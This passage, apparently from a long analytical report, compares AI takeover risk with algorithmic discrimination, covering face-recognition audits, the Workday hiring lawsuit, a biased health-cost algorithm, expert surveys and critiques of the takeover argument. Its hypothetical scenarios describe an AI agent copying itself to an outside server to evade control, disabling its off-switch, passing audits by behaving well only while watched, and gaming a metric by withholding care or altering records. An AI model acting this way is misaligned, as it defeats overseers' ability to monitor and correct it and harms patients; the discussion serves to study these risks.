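Suppose a tool has *v* at 80% and *m* at 20% for two groups of 1,000 people, and 500 people reoffend in the first group and 200 in the second. In the first group, it flags 400 reoffenders and 100 others, so 20% of the people who would not have reoffended get a false alarm. In the second, it flags 160 reoffenders and 40 others, so the false alarm rate is 5%. Unless the tool predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend equally often, somebody has to choose which kind of equality to give up, and engineers can't make that choice on technical grounds. The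 figures for *p* are also doubtful, because they are usually based on arrests, and police do not patrol every neighbourhood equally.

Bias can also appear when a customer uses a system in a setting its makers never tested. Software that ranks nurses well in one country may misread foreign qualifications in another, and a face-matching program that works on passport photographs may fail on a blurred frame from a shop's camera.

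### "Gender Shades" and what followed

Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study *Gender Shades* is the best-known evidence in this field. They tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classified faces as male or female. Around 80% or more of the faces in two widely used test sets had lighter skin, so the researchers collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each by skin type and gender. Error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women they were 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM.

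All three companies released new versions within months. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test for a 2019 paper, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. Amazon, which the first study had not covered, had an error rate of 31% for the same group. This is good evidence that publicly naming companies can get a defect fixed quickly, although the three companies could study the test before it was repeated.

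Police use face recognition to identify people, which is a different task from guessing gender. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. The fairest algorithms were also among the most accurate. A month later, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after software matched his driving-licence photograph to an image from a shop. Under a settlement in 2024, the police agreed not to arrest anyone based on a face-recognition match alone. In 2020, IBM left the general face-recognition business and Amazon stopped selling its product to the police.

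### Hiring software

Recent audits focus on language models, which can read a résumé and score it. In a 2025 study in *PNAS Nexus*, Jiafu An and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with randomly assigned names that signalled the applicant's gender and race. Among equally qualified applicants, the models scored women higher and Black men lower. The researchers estimated that these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

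A three-point gap matters more when the employer is more selective. If an employer selects 50% of one group and 47% of another, the second group's selection rate is 94% of the first's. If it selects 10% and 7%, the second group's rate is only 70% of the first's, below the 80% that American regulators have long used as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination. The models in the audit date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. People also discriminate. For a 2022 study, Patrick Kline and colleagues sent some 83,000 fictitious applications to large American employers and found that distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points.

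A prejudiced manager, however, affects hiring at one employer, while a popular program may affect it at thousands. Suppose a qualified applicant has a 30% chance of being wrongly turned down by each of ten employers. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all ten turn the applicant down is about six in a million. If they all use the same program and it gives them all the same answer, the chance is 30%.

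Employers usually say that a person makes the final hiring decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues tested how well this protects candidates from a biased AI. They asked 528 people to choose among equally qualified candidates, with and without advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants picked candidates of every race at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time. The participants were online volunteers with nothing at stake, so a recruiter who has to work with the new colleague might choose more carefully.

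The largest court case about such software began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, had applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that use Workday's platform, and none of them hired him. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* quotes him telling the Wall Street Journal that one rejection arrived at about 1:30 in the morning on a weekend. He concluded that no person had read his application. The timing suggests automation but isn't evidence of discrimination. To argue that the software discriminates, the applicants rely on disparate impact, the legal doctrine that a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even unintentionally.

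In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed applicants over 40 to pursue their age claims together. Workday objected that the group could include hundreds of millions of people, since employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its tools in the relevant period, according to Proskauer's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*. The judge answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice," according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 she also rejected Workday's argument that California's anti-discrimination laws do not cover people outside the state who apply for jobs outside it.

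The applicants now want to sue as a class over race, sex and disability as well as age. They argue that Workday's tools rely on historical hiring data and apply common screening logic across employers, a lawyer explains in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to refuse, saying that the workers cannot show the tools were used against them in the same way (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*). Much therefore depends on whether different employers using the same software are really making the same decision. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the judge will hear arguments about the class in March, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*.

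No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The company denies that they do. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, it says that its technology "looks only at job qualifications" and that customers keep full control of hiring. This does not answer the claim about proxies, because an employment history is a qualification that can also reveal an illness. The case also does not fit well with the claim that present harms can be remedied now, since the parties are still arguing about who may sue after almost four years. In 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact, so cases like this one now depend largely on private plaintiffs.

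It is hard to say how common such discrimination is. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) sorted the 869 incidents in a public database of AI failures as of January 2025, and found that the largest share involved malicious use and misinformation. But the database relies on news reports, and victims of discrimination may not know about it. An applicant whom software unfairly ranks low sees only a rejection, while someone cheated by a deepfake usually finds out. Experts quoted by Boursorama suspect this is why there have been so few lawsuits over discrimination.

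### Who is responsible

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter cited a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argues that language models stitch together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning, and that they repeat the prejudices in their training text. Gebru had lost her job at Google after refusing to withdraw the paper.

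The four were unhappy to be cited. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. The summary of *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, says the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". The four wanted regulators to require transparency, hold builders accountable and prevent exploitative labour practices. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds encourages people to blame the machine for its owners' decisions.

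In the Workday case, for example, saying "the algorithm rejected him" leaves out the company that designed the ranking and the employer that bought it. Workday says its customers make the decisions, and a customer can say it relied on the ranking, so a rejected applicant may find that neither company admits to rejecting him.

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna extend the complaint in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They regard "AI" as a marketing term for a collection of unrelated technologies and prefer to speak of automation, because people then ask what a company is automating, who profits and who loses. In their view, those who promise that AI will save the world and those who fear that it will end it make the same mistake of believing the companies' claims about its power.

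The book makes two independent claims. The first is that the systems are far less capable than both camps believe, an empirical claim that gets harder to defend as the systems improve. The second is that companies remain responsible for what they build, which would still be true of a superintelligence. Christiano, for one, traces the danger to the way companies score their models. Saying that an agent pursued a goal need not excuse the people who trained it, just as saying that a dog attacked someone doesn't excuse its owner, but this way of speaking makes it easier to overlook the people responsible.

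### Present and future victims

The four researchers who wrote Stochastic Parrots also object to longtermism, the moral view they see behind the pause letter. Longtermism holds that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do now, because most of the people who will ever live may live then. Axbom's *I also urge you to read this just-published message* (2023) quotes a passage in which the four associate the Future of Life Institute with a future of space colonies and "trillions of digital people".

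The objection has force because of the arithmetic. If a trillion people might live in the future, then lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth a million lives in expectation. A research grant with that small a chance of preventing extinction is therefore worth more than a programme certain to save 900,000 people today. Nobody can check the estimates of a trillion and one in a million, whereas the 900,000 are living people who can be identified.

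But the takeover argument can rest on the danger to people alive today. In early May 2023 Hinton guessed that AI would become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, though "without much confidence", according to *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*. If he was roughly right, most of the people at risk are already alive, including those whom biased software harms today. Someone who gives no weight to the far future could still put the takeover risk first, but only if they believed a takeover was reasonably likely to happen soon.

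Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in Undark in 2023 that society could in theory attend to both kinds of risk. He thought this unlikely because "money and attention are finite" and the people issuing the warnings asked for "priority". Reducing discrimination, surveillance and job losses would require staff and cut into companies' profits, while he expected work on extinction to produce vague papers, workshops and some donations to friendly laboratories. He suspected that this made the distant danger more comfortable to discuss.

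Later researchers have tested whether warnings about AI takeover draw attention away from bias and discrimination. Even if the two causes compete for attention, they need not compete for funding. Hinton told a Toronto audience in June 2023 that 99 very smart people were trying to make AI better for every one working out how to stop it taking over (Hall, 2023, *Six Areas of Concern from the 'Godfather of AI'*). Funding for either cause could come from the money spent on making AI better.

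### Hinton and Whittaker

*A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk* quotes a CNN interview from 2 May 2023 in which the interviewer asked Hinton whether he wished he had stood behind earlier whistleblowers such as Gebru. Hinton replied that their concerns were "rather different" from his and that it is easier to speak out after leaving a company. He added that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

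Whittaker answered within days in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. She called it "stunning" that anyone would say present harms were not existential when Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers felt them most. She heard Hinton's remark as "Those aren't existential to me", coming from a rich man whose own life they did not affect. She also said she had not seen him at any rally when she and others were risking their jobs.

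Hinton and Whittaker were using the word "existential" in different senses. Hinton meant a threat to humanity as a whole, and in that sense a biased hiring program is clearly less serious than a takeover. Whittaker meant a threat to a person's existence, which losing a livelihood or being wrongly jailed can be. Hinton was also making a comparison, and had not said that discrimination was unimportant. But the question was about solidarity, and he answered it by ranking the dangers. Whittaker's criticism on that point would be valid even if Hinton were right about superintelligence.

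Her reply was weaker on the danger itself. She said there was no evidence that large models had "the spark of consciousness", but Hinton's argument does not require consciousness. She also said people could still unplug the servers, which Hinton doubts they could do in time. Her main concern was that a handful of corporations decide what the technology does and whom it serves.

Mitchell made a similar complaint to the Associated Press that week. After listing discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography, she said, "He's skipping over all of those things to worry about something farther off" (O'Brien, 2023, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*).

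Hinton explained his ranking more fully in Toronto that June. He put bias first on a list of six concerns but called it "relatively easy to fix" compared with the rest, provided the aim was a system significantly less biased than the one it replaced. The quick repairs after *Gender Shades* support his view when the bias comes from missing data, but Chouldechova's formula and the Workday case don't, because they involve disagreements about what a fair result would be and who owes it to whom. His standard is also harder to apply than it sounds, since a hospital would have to know how biased its managers were before it could tell whether the software was an improvement.

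### *Nature*'s editorial and the reply

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* sided with the critics in an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editorial argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, and that this race helps technology firms attract investment and resist regulation. It also argued that the image allows a homogeneous group of executives and technologists to dominate the discussion and crowd out people who know about the harms already under way.

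The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price replied first with the historian Matthew Connelly and then alone. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing seven people, engineers had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management had put the risk of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that might kill everyone.

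Even at that limit, the expected loss among eight billion people is 800 lives, and at a 1% risk it is 80 million. Price concludes that anyone who wants to set the danger aside carries a much heavier burden of proof than anyone who wants it examined, and that *Nature* had not come close to meeting it.

One objection to Price's argument is that it lets anyone demand attention by inventing a large enough disaster. Price accepts this when the probability is tiny, but says that experts' estimates for AI are far from tiny. His argument therefore depends on how good those estimates are, and Christiano himself calls such numbers subjective. Still, *Nature* gave no estimate of its own, and it would have needed to defend a low number as much as a high one.

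Price's principle shows only that a small chance of an immense harm deserves a serious assessment. He claims no more than that, and he wants work on present harms to continue alongside it. To set priorities, a regulator with ten million dollars to spend also has to know what the money would achieve. If it pays for audits of hiring software, it can count the defects found and repaired a year later, but it may have no comparable way to tell whether research on controlling a superintelligence has reduced the risk at all.

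## How the two concerns differ and where they meet

A regulator choosing between audits of hiring software and research on superintelligence would be comparing two very different problems. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) lists control and discrimination as separate risks and leaves them unranked because their importance may vary with context and over time.

| | Loss of control | Bias and discrimination |
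|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | People cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system | A system treats some groups of people worse than others |
| How capable the system must be | Extremely capable for a takeover, much less so for a brief escape | A simple formula is enough |
| Whom it harms | In a takeover, potentially everyone | Particular groups, often ones that already face discrimination |
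| What counts as evidence | Experiments, incidents with weaker systems, reasoning about future ones | Outcomes compared across groups, individual cases |
| Whether people can undo the harm | Usually after a brief escape, probably not after a takeover | They can usually repair the system, but not always the damage to its victims |
| Who is responsible | Mainly the developers of the most capable models, and governments | The developer and the organisation that uses the system |
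| Which remedy applies | Secure computers, limits on what agents may do, alignment research, not building some systems | Audits, better data and labels, lawsuits, bans on some uses |

The hospital's AI purchasing agent could escape its staff's control using ordinary computer skills and a payment card. Discrimination doesn't require AI, since a paper form that deducts points for a gap in employment also discriminates. So if AI is much weaker than companies claim, the takeover argument loses a premise, but the argument about bias does not. Employers who trust a weak system may even do more harm with it.

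In a takeover, the people who built the system would lose power along with everyone else. In the PBS interview published by Bennett and Cuevas, Hinton said he wanted to add this threat to the others partly because countries could cooperate on it, as they did to reduce the chance of nuclear war. Countries have less common ground on discrimination because some governments want it. Hinton said that some defence departments would like machines that "kill people of a particular kind".

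The evidence also differs in kind. Rao and colleagues found that the risks AI developers tend to list in their documentation, such as technical limitations, safety problems and bias, account for over half of the incidents in a public database. The risks that researchers emphasise, including threats to human agency, account for fewer than 15%. This is a good reason to take the developers' list seriously, but it is weak evidence about takeover, because a record of past incidents cannot include an event that has not happened yet and would happen only once. In 1940 a similar record would have shown no deaths from nuclear weapons. An imaginary disaster would also be missing from the record, however, so the takeover argument still needs support from the behaviour of existing systems.

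Present harms can be irreversible too. An expert surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of formulas that overestimate kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and are more likely to die waiting. Those deaths can't be undone, but doctors can still replace the formulas. After an AI takeover, people could no longer make such corrections.

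### What each kind of test would miss

A bias audit compares a system's results across groups. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* describes two common standards. Demographic parity requires the system to give positive results equally often in each group. Equalized odds requires both its true positive rate and its false positive rate to be the same across groups.

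Suppose auditors check whether the purchasing agent gets supplies to wards where most patients are poor as promptly as to wards where most are rich. They find that 98% of deliveries to both kinds of ward arrive on time. The agent also copies itself to a rented server every night. It still passes the audit, because the copying affects all wards equally and leaves no trace in the delivery records.

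The auditors could also look at the server logs, but a takeover attempt might be a single rare event. Discrimination shows up as a pattern over many decisions, and a few thousand applicants in each group are usually enough to reveal a three-point gap in hiring rates. If an agent does something dangerous once in 100,000 decisions, however, an audit of 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of including it. A capable agent might also recognise the audit and behave well until it ended, whereas software that only ranks job applicants normally gives the same answer whether or not anyone is checking.

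A test of control can just as easily miss discrimination. The hospital's staff can switch off the software that ranks nurses at any time, and it only produces a list, so it would pass any such test while still rating good older nurses too low.

Better control of AI can even make discrimination worse. One expert in the survey by Saeri and colleagues says that governments already choose to use AI to discriminate, and mentions the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. A government with that aim wants a system that reliably obeys, and aligning the system with the government's wishes does not protect the victims.

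### An algorithm that predicted cost

In both arguments, though, trouble can start when developers train a system on a poor stand-in for what they want. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines an example from American health care. Hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are scarce, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

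The researchers took the scores that one widely used tool gave 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, and compared them with the patients' medical records. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be considerably sicker to get the same score.

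Black patients made up 17.7% of the group above the threshold. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until those at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share to 46.5%.

The software predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year, without using race. Its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average, and the software treated this lower spending as a sign of better health. Obermeyer and colleagues point to research on possible reasons for the lower spending, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

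An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found nothing wrong. More accurate predictions would not have helped, because even perfect ones would have reproduced the whole gap.

Human review corrected only a little of the bias. Doctors could consider any patient with a score in the top 45%, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

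Changing what the software predicted worked much better. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own records of almost 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer used the same data and training method but trained the software to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The change helped the software recognise sick Black patients, but those patients still had the same difficulty getting ordinary care, which had caused the bias.

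### Where the likeness to takeover ends

The hospitals wanted to know which patients were ill, but they trained the system on the cost of care. In the takeover argument, developers want honest, useful work but train on ratings or test results. In both cases, the system can do very well on the measure it was trained on without doing what was wanted, and someone who checks only that measure will not see the problem.

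But the hospital software only produces a number. Suppose a hospital instead scored an AI agent on the accuracy of its cost predictions and let it book appointments. The agent could make a low prediction come true by not booking the patient an appointment. A more capable agent might alter the billing records, and it would also have a reason to resist retraining.

Better technology therefore affects the two harms differently. The bias from predicting cost cannot exceed the existing difference in spending, and it does not grow as the software improves. In the takeover argument, the gap between the measure and the aim becomes more dangerous as the system finds more ways to exploit it.

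The correction also depended on conditions that proponents of the takeover argument say might not hold. The researchers found the bias by looking at diagnoses and blood tests that the software could not change, and the software did nothing to prevent its retraining. The case is therefore good evidence that a measure that looks sensible can go badly wrong on a large scale without its users noticing, but it is no evidence that a system trained on such a measure will seek control.

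### What 272 experts thought

Saeri and colleagues tried to put both kinds of risk on one scale. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025. It began with 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round.

The experts rated 24 risks, each rating only those they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming organisations and governments carried on as usual, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risk. For example, one expert on discrimination put 70% on substantial harm and 30% on severe harm under the first assumption.

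On average, experts gave AI that pursues its own goals against human ones about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe if nothing changed, and 9% with pragmatic efforts. Neither this risk nor discrimination was among the five with the highest average severity. With pragmatic efforts, only five of the 24 risks kept a chance of catastrophe above 10%, and none fell below 5%. Discrimination and misaligned AI were both between 5% and 10%, much closer together than one would expect from the public argument between Hinton and Whittaker.

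The closeness is partly due to how the study defined catastrophe. An outcome counted if it caused more than a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion, or "systemic oppression at global scale". Human extinction falls into the same top category, so the results can be used to compare how likely each risk is to pass a very high threshold, but not how far beyond it the harm would go. Two risks that each have a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe would look the same on the study's scale, even if one would kill a million people and the other all eight billion. The expected deaths would be 90,000 for the first and 720 million for the second.

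The thresholds for different kinds of harm may not match either. Saeri and colleagues suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime, which is also in the top category, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The five-year limit also leaves out a takeover in 2035 and the slow effects of shutting a group out of good jobs for a generation.

Of the 272 experts, 100 claimed expertise in unfair discrimination and 125 in AI that pursues its own goals, and the two groups may also have had different ideas of what is severe. Some experts disagreed about what they were rating. One counted a coding agent that deletes part of a company's database as AI pursuing its own goal, while another argued that AI has no goals of its own and that the harm comes from human values built into the model.

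The percentages should be treated with caution. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, although the tournaments used a higher threshold for catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

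The study also did not examine which risks would be cheapest to reduce, so it does not show how the regulator should spend ten million dollars. Its results are fairly clear about who should act. For nearly all 24 risks, experts rated the responsibility of the developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern it at four or five out of five. They rated the responsibility of the people affected much lower, usually at two or three.

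### Attempts to join the two concerns

If the same companies and governments are responsible for both problems, the people worried about each might do better to work together. Stephen Cave, who took part in the Delphi study, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote it, had argued for this in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. Their paper, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the division of the field into two camps a mistake. Research that makes today's systems easier to understand could help with more powerful ones, and the rules and institutions that governments create now will shape what governments can do later. For instance, a law that let inspectors examine hospital software could give them experience they would need with a more dangerous system.

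Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone objected in 2020 that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up several questions, including how advanced the AI is, when its effects are felt, how certain they are and how extreme they would be. A risk can be near-term in one of these respects and long-term in another. For example, a gradual loss of control could begin with the systems hospitals already use and have its worst effects decades later.

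The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh goes further and treats present harms as a possible route to an existential catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, first circulated in 2024, she distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure infrastructure and rights violations weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. Her scenario ends with a large cyberattack. Unlike gradual loss of control, this route does not require people to hand their decisions to AI, and it may end with no AI in charge.

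Discrimination could contribute by reducing trust. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research that traces some Black patients' distrust of health care to past abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. If patients learn that software also passed them over, more of them may ignore a hospital's advice, which would endanger everyone in a severe epidemic.

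It is hard to show that such harms accumulate. Societies repair damage, as the manufacturer of the hospital software began to do, and nobody knows how much distrust or surveillance would bring a country close to collapse. Without a way to measure this, almost any harm could count as a contribution to existential risk. Many people who work on discrimination may not want this justification anyway. For them, denying care to sick patients is wrong because of what it does to those patients, whether or not it makes civilisation more fragile.

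Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a more modest alliance in 2021, based on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement," in which people support the same measure for different reasons. Someone worried about biased hiring and someone worried about takeover could both support independent inspections of AI companies without settling whose concern matters more.

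However, agreements of this kind can hide conflicts. Once a law creates inspectors, someone has to decide whether they spend the next year on hiring software or on agents that might escape human control. An inspector who can find unequal rejection rates may not know how to test whether an agent would copy itself. The four Stochastic Parrots researchers could also fear that an alliance would make longtermism more respectable.

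The two sides sometimes need opposite things. Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the bias in the hospital software only because they had unusual access to its data and design, which companies normally keep secret. People who study discrimination therefore often want companies to open their systems to outsiders, and some want them to publish the weights of their models. Someone who fears a takeover may want the weights of the most capable models locked away, because nobody can recall the copies once they are published. Companies could let approved researchers examine a model on secure computers, but then a company or a government would choose the researchers and might exclude its critics.

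## The case that the takeover argument fails

Someone can consider discrimination the more urgent problem and still accept every step of the takeover argument. Other critics think at least one step is wrong. The best known is Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The critics doubt that present methods lead to superintelligence, that such a system would seek control, that intelligence would give it power, and that people would be unable to stop it. The argument needs all its premises, so one successful objection could defeat it.

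### Superintelligence from present methods

In September 2026, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build a superintelligence. He was replying to several employees of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, who had warned that AI could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport wrote that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that making today's language models bigger won't be nearly enough. He still thinks the companies are dangerous. He called OpenAI's tests before the Hugging Face break-in reckless, comparing them to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one avoids crashing long enough to win a contest. But he expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

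LeCun has a more technical reason for the same conclusion. A language model learns from text, and he thinks text contains too little about how the physical world behaves for the model to plan well there. In talks from 2023, he also argued that errors accumulate. If each word has a probability *e* of making an answer wrong, an answer of *n* words is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, that probability is 37% for 1,000 words and almost zero for 10,000.

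The formula assumes that errors are permanent. An agent that writes a program can run it, read the error message and fix the mistake, so a longer task also gives it more chances to recover. This is probably why agents now complete some of the ten-hour freelance jobs that Christiano cited, although the formula implies that success would be nearly impossible. LeCun has not changed his mind; in September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him as calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

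A reader who commented on Newport's essay pointed to ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI model scored 0.5% when the games came out in March 2026. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% using the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% using software that managed the model's memory with OpenAI's own methods. These scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models only repeat what they have read. But the games have clear rules and quick feedback, and the gap between the two scores shows how much a model still depends on software that people design.

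Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *The Myth of AGI* that a machine with unlimited general intelligence is an illusion, because people build machines for particular purposes. Even if he is right, the takeover argument requires little more than a system that is better than people at hacking, persuasion and planning, and such a system could still be poor at many other things.

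In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which each improved AI builds a better one faster than before. He argues that good ideas usually get harder to find. Doubling the density of a chip, for example, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research also has bottlenecks, so speeding up one part may achieve little.

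His point about ideas depends on whether each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than it increases the work needed for the next one. Suppose the first doubling of an AI's research ability takes 12 months. The improved AI makes research *m* times faster, but the next doubling needs *k* times as much work, so it takes 12 × *k* / *m* months. If *k* is 3 and *m* is 2, the next doublings take 18 and then 27 months, and progress slows down. If *k* is 1.5 instead, they take 9 and then under 7 months, and any number of doublings would fit into four years. Bottlenecks prevent this acceleration from continuing indefinitely. If a fifth of research time goes on experiments that can't be sped up, research can never become more than five times faster, however clever the AI is.

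In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) claims that the record up to November 2025 contains "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion. He says that people had conceived every major advance in AI design and that returns were falling. Annual spending on AI research rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on a well-known exam for language models fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The exam is a poor measure of falling returns, because scores cannot exceed 100% and the best models were already close to that. The growth in spending is better evidence, since companies have so far bought progress with more chips and more staff.

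The evidence has changed since then, though it still shows no intelligence explosion. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind those figures. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Two cases can't settle much, and newer models may do better, but these results suggest that AI had automated the programming well before it could judge what to try and whether a result was any good.

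So Thorstad's objection holds up better than Newport's. An intelligence explosion requires self-sustaining progress, and in 2026 people still chose the research questions, checked the answers and paid for the chips. But a takeover doesn't require an explosion. If AI systems became better than people over twenty years of ordinary research, the other premises would still apply, although people would have much longer to prepare.

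### The wish to dominate

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. Humans evolved in groups where high rank brought food and mates, so they came to desire it. AI did not evolve this way, they argued, and will have such a drive only if someone builds it in. LeCun often cites orangutans, which are clever but mostly solitary and show little interest in ruling over one another.

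The technology journalist Carl Franzen takes a more hopeful view in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). He believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that an AI's intelligence does not determine its goals, was meant to answer this kind of claim. However, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that the takeover argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that outdoes people at everything needs general intelligence, which in humans includes thinking about which goals are worth having, while a machine that keeps pursuing a foolish goal needs only skill at finding ways to achieve it. They conclude that the same machine need not do both. This shows that a superintelligence might reconsider its goals, but not that it would end up with goals that suit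 people.

The subgoal argument is a more direct answer to LeCun, because it holds even if everything he says about evolution is true. A traveller wants a railway ticket without having an inborn love of tickets. Similarly, the hospital's purchasing agent gained from disabling its switch, even without any ambition, because it could not stock the wards while it was off.

When Russell made this reply to LeCun in a public exchange in 2019, LeCun said that designers would have to be rather incompetent not to be able to add new terms to a machine's objective when it did something bad that they had not foreseen. For example, the hospital could make the agent lose more for touching its switch than it could ever gain by stocking the wards. This works if designers can write down the objective, as they could in the kind of AI LeCun wants to build. The developers of today's models choose how to score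 a model during training, but they cannot simply write a rule into the goals that result. They would also have to notice the bad behaviour while the system still let them change it.

LeCun is therefore right that a capable system need not seek control. It may still do so as a means to another goal, as in the subgoal argument, even if it doesn't want power for its own sake. Whether it does depends on how people design it.

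### The off-switch game

An agent that is unsure what people want can have a reason to leave its switch alone, as the purchasing agent did with its large order. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues showed this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) for a general game between a robot and a human. The robot moves first. It can act at once without consulting the human, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

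The action is worth *U* to the human, where *U* can be positive or negative. Switching the robot off is worth 0. The robot has only a belief about *U*, but the human can tell whether the action is good.

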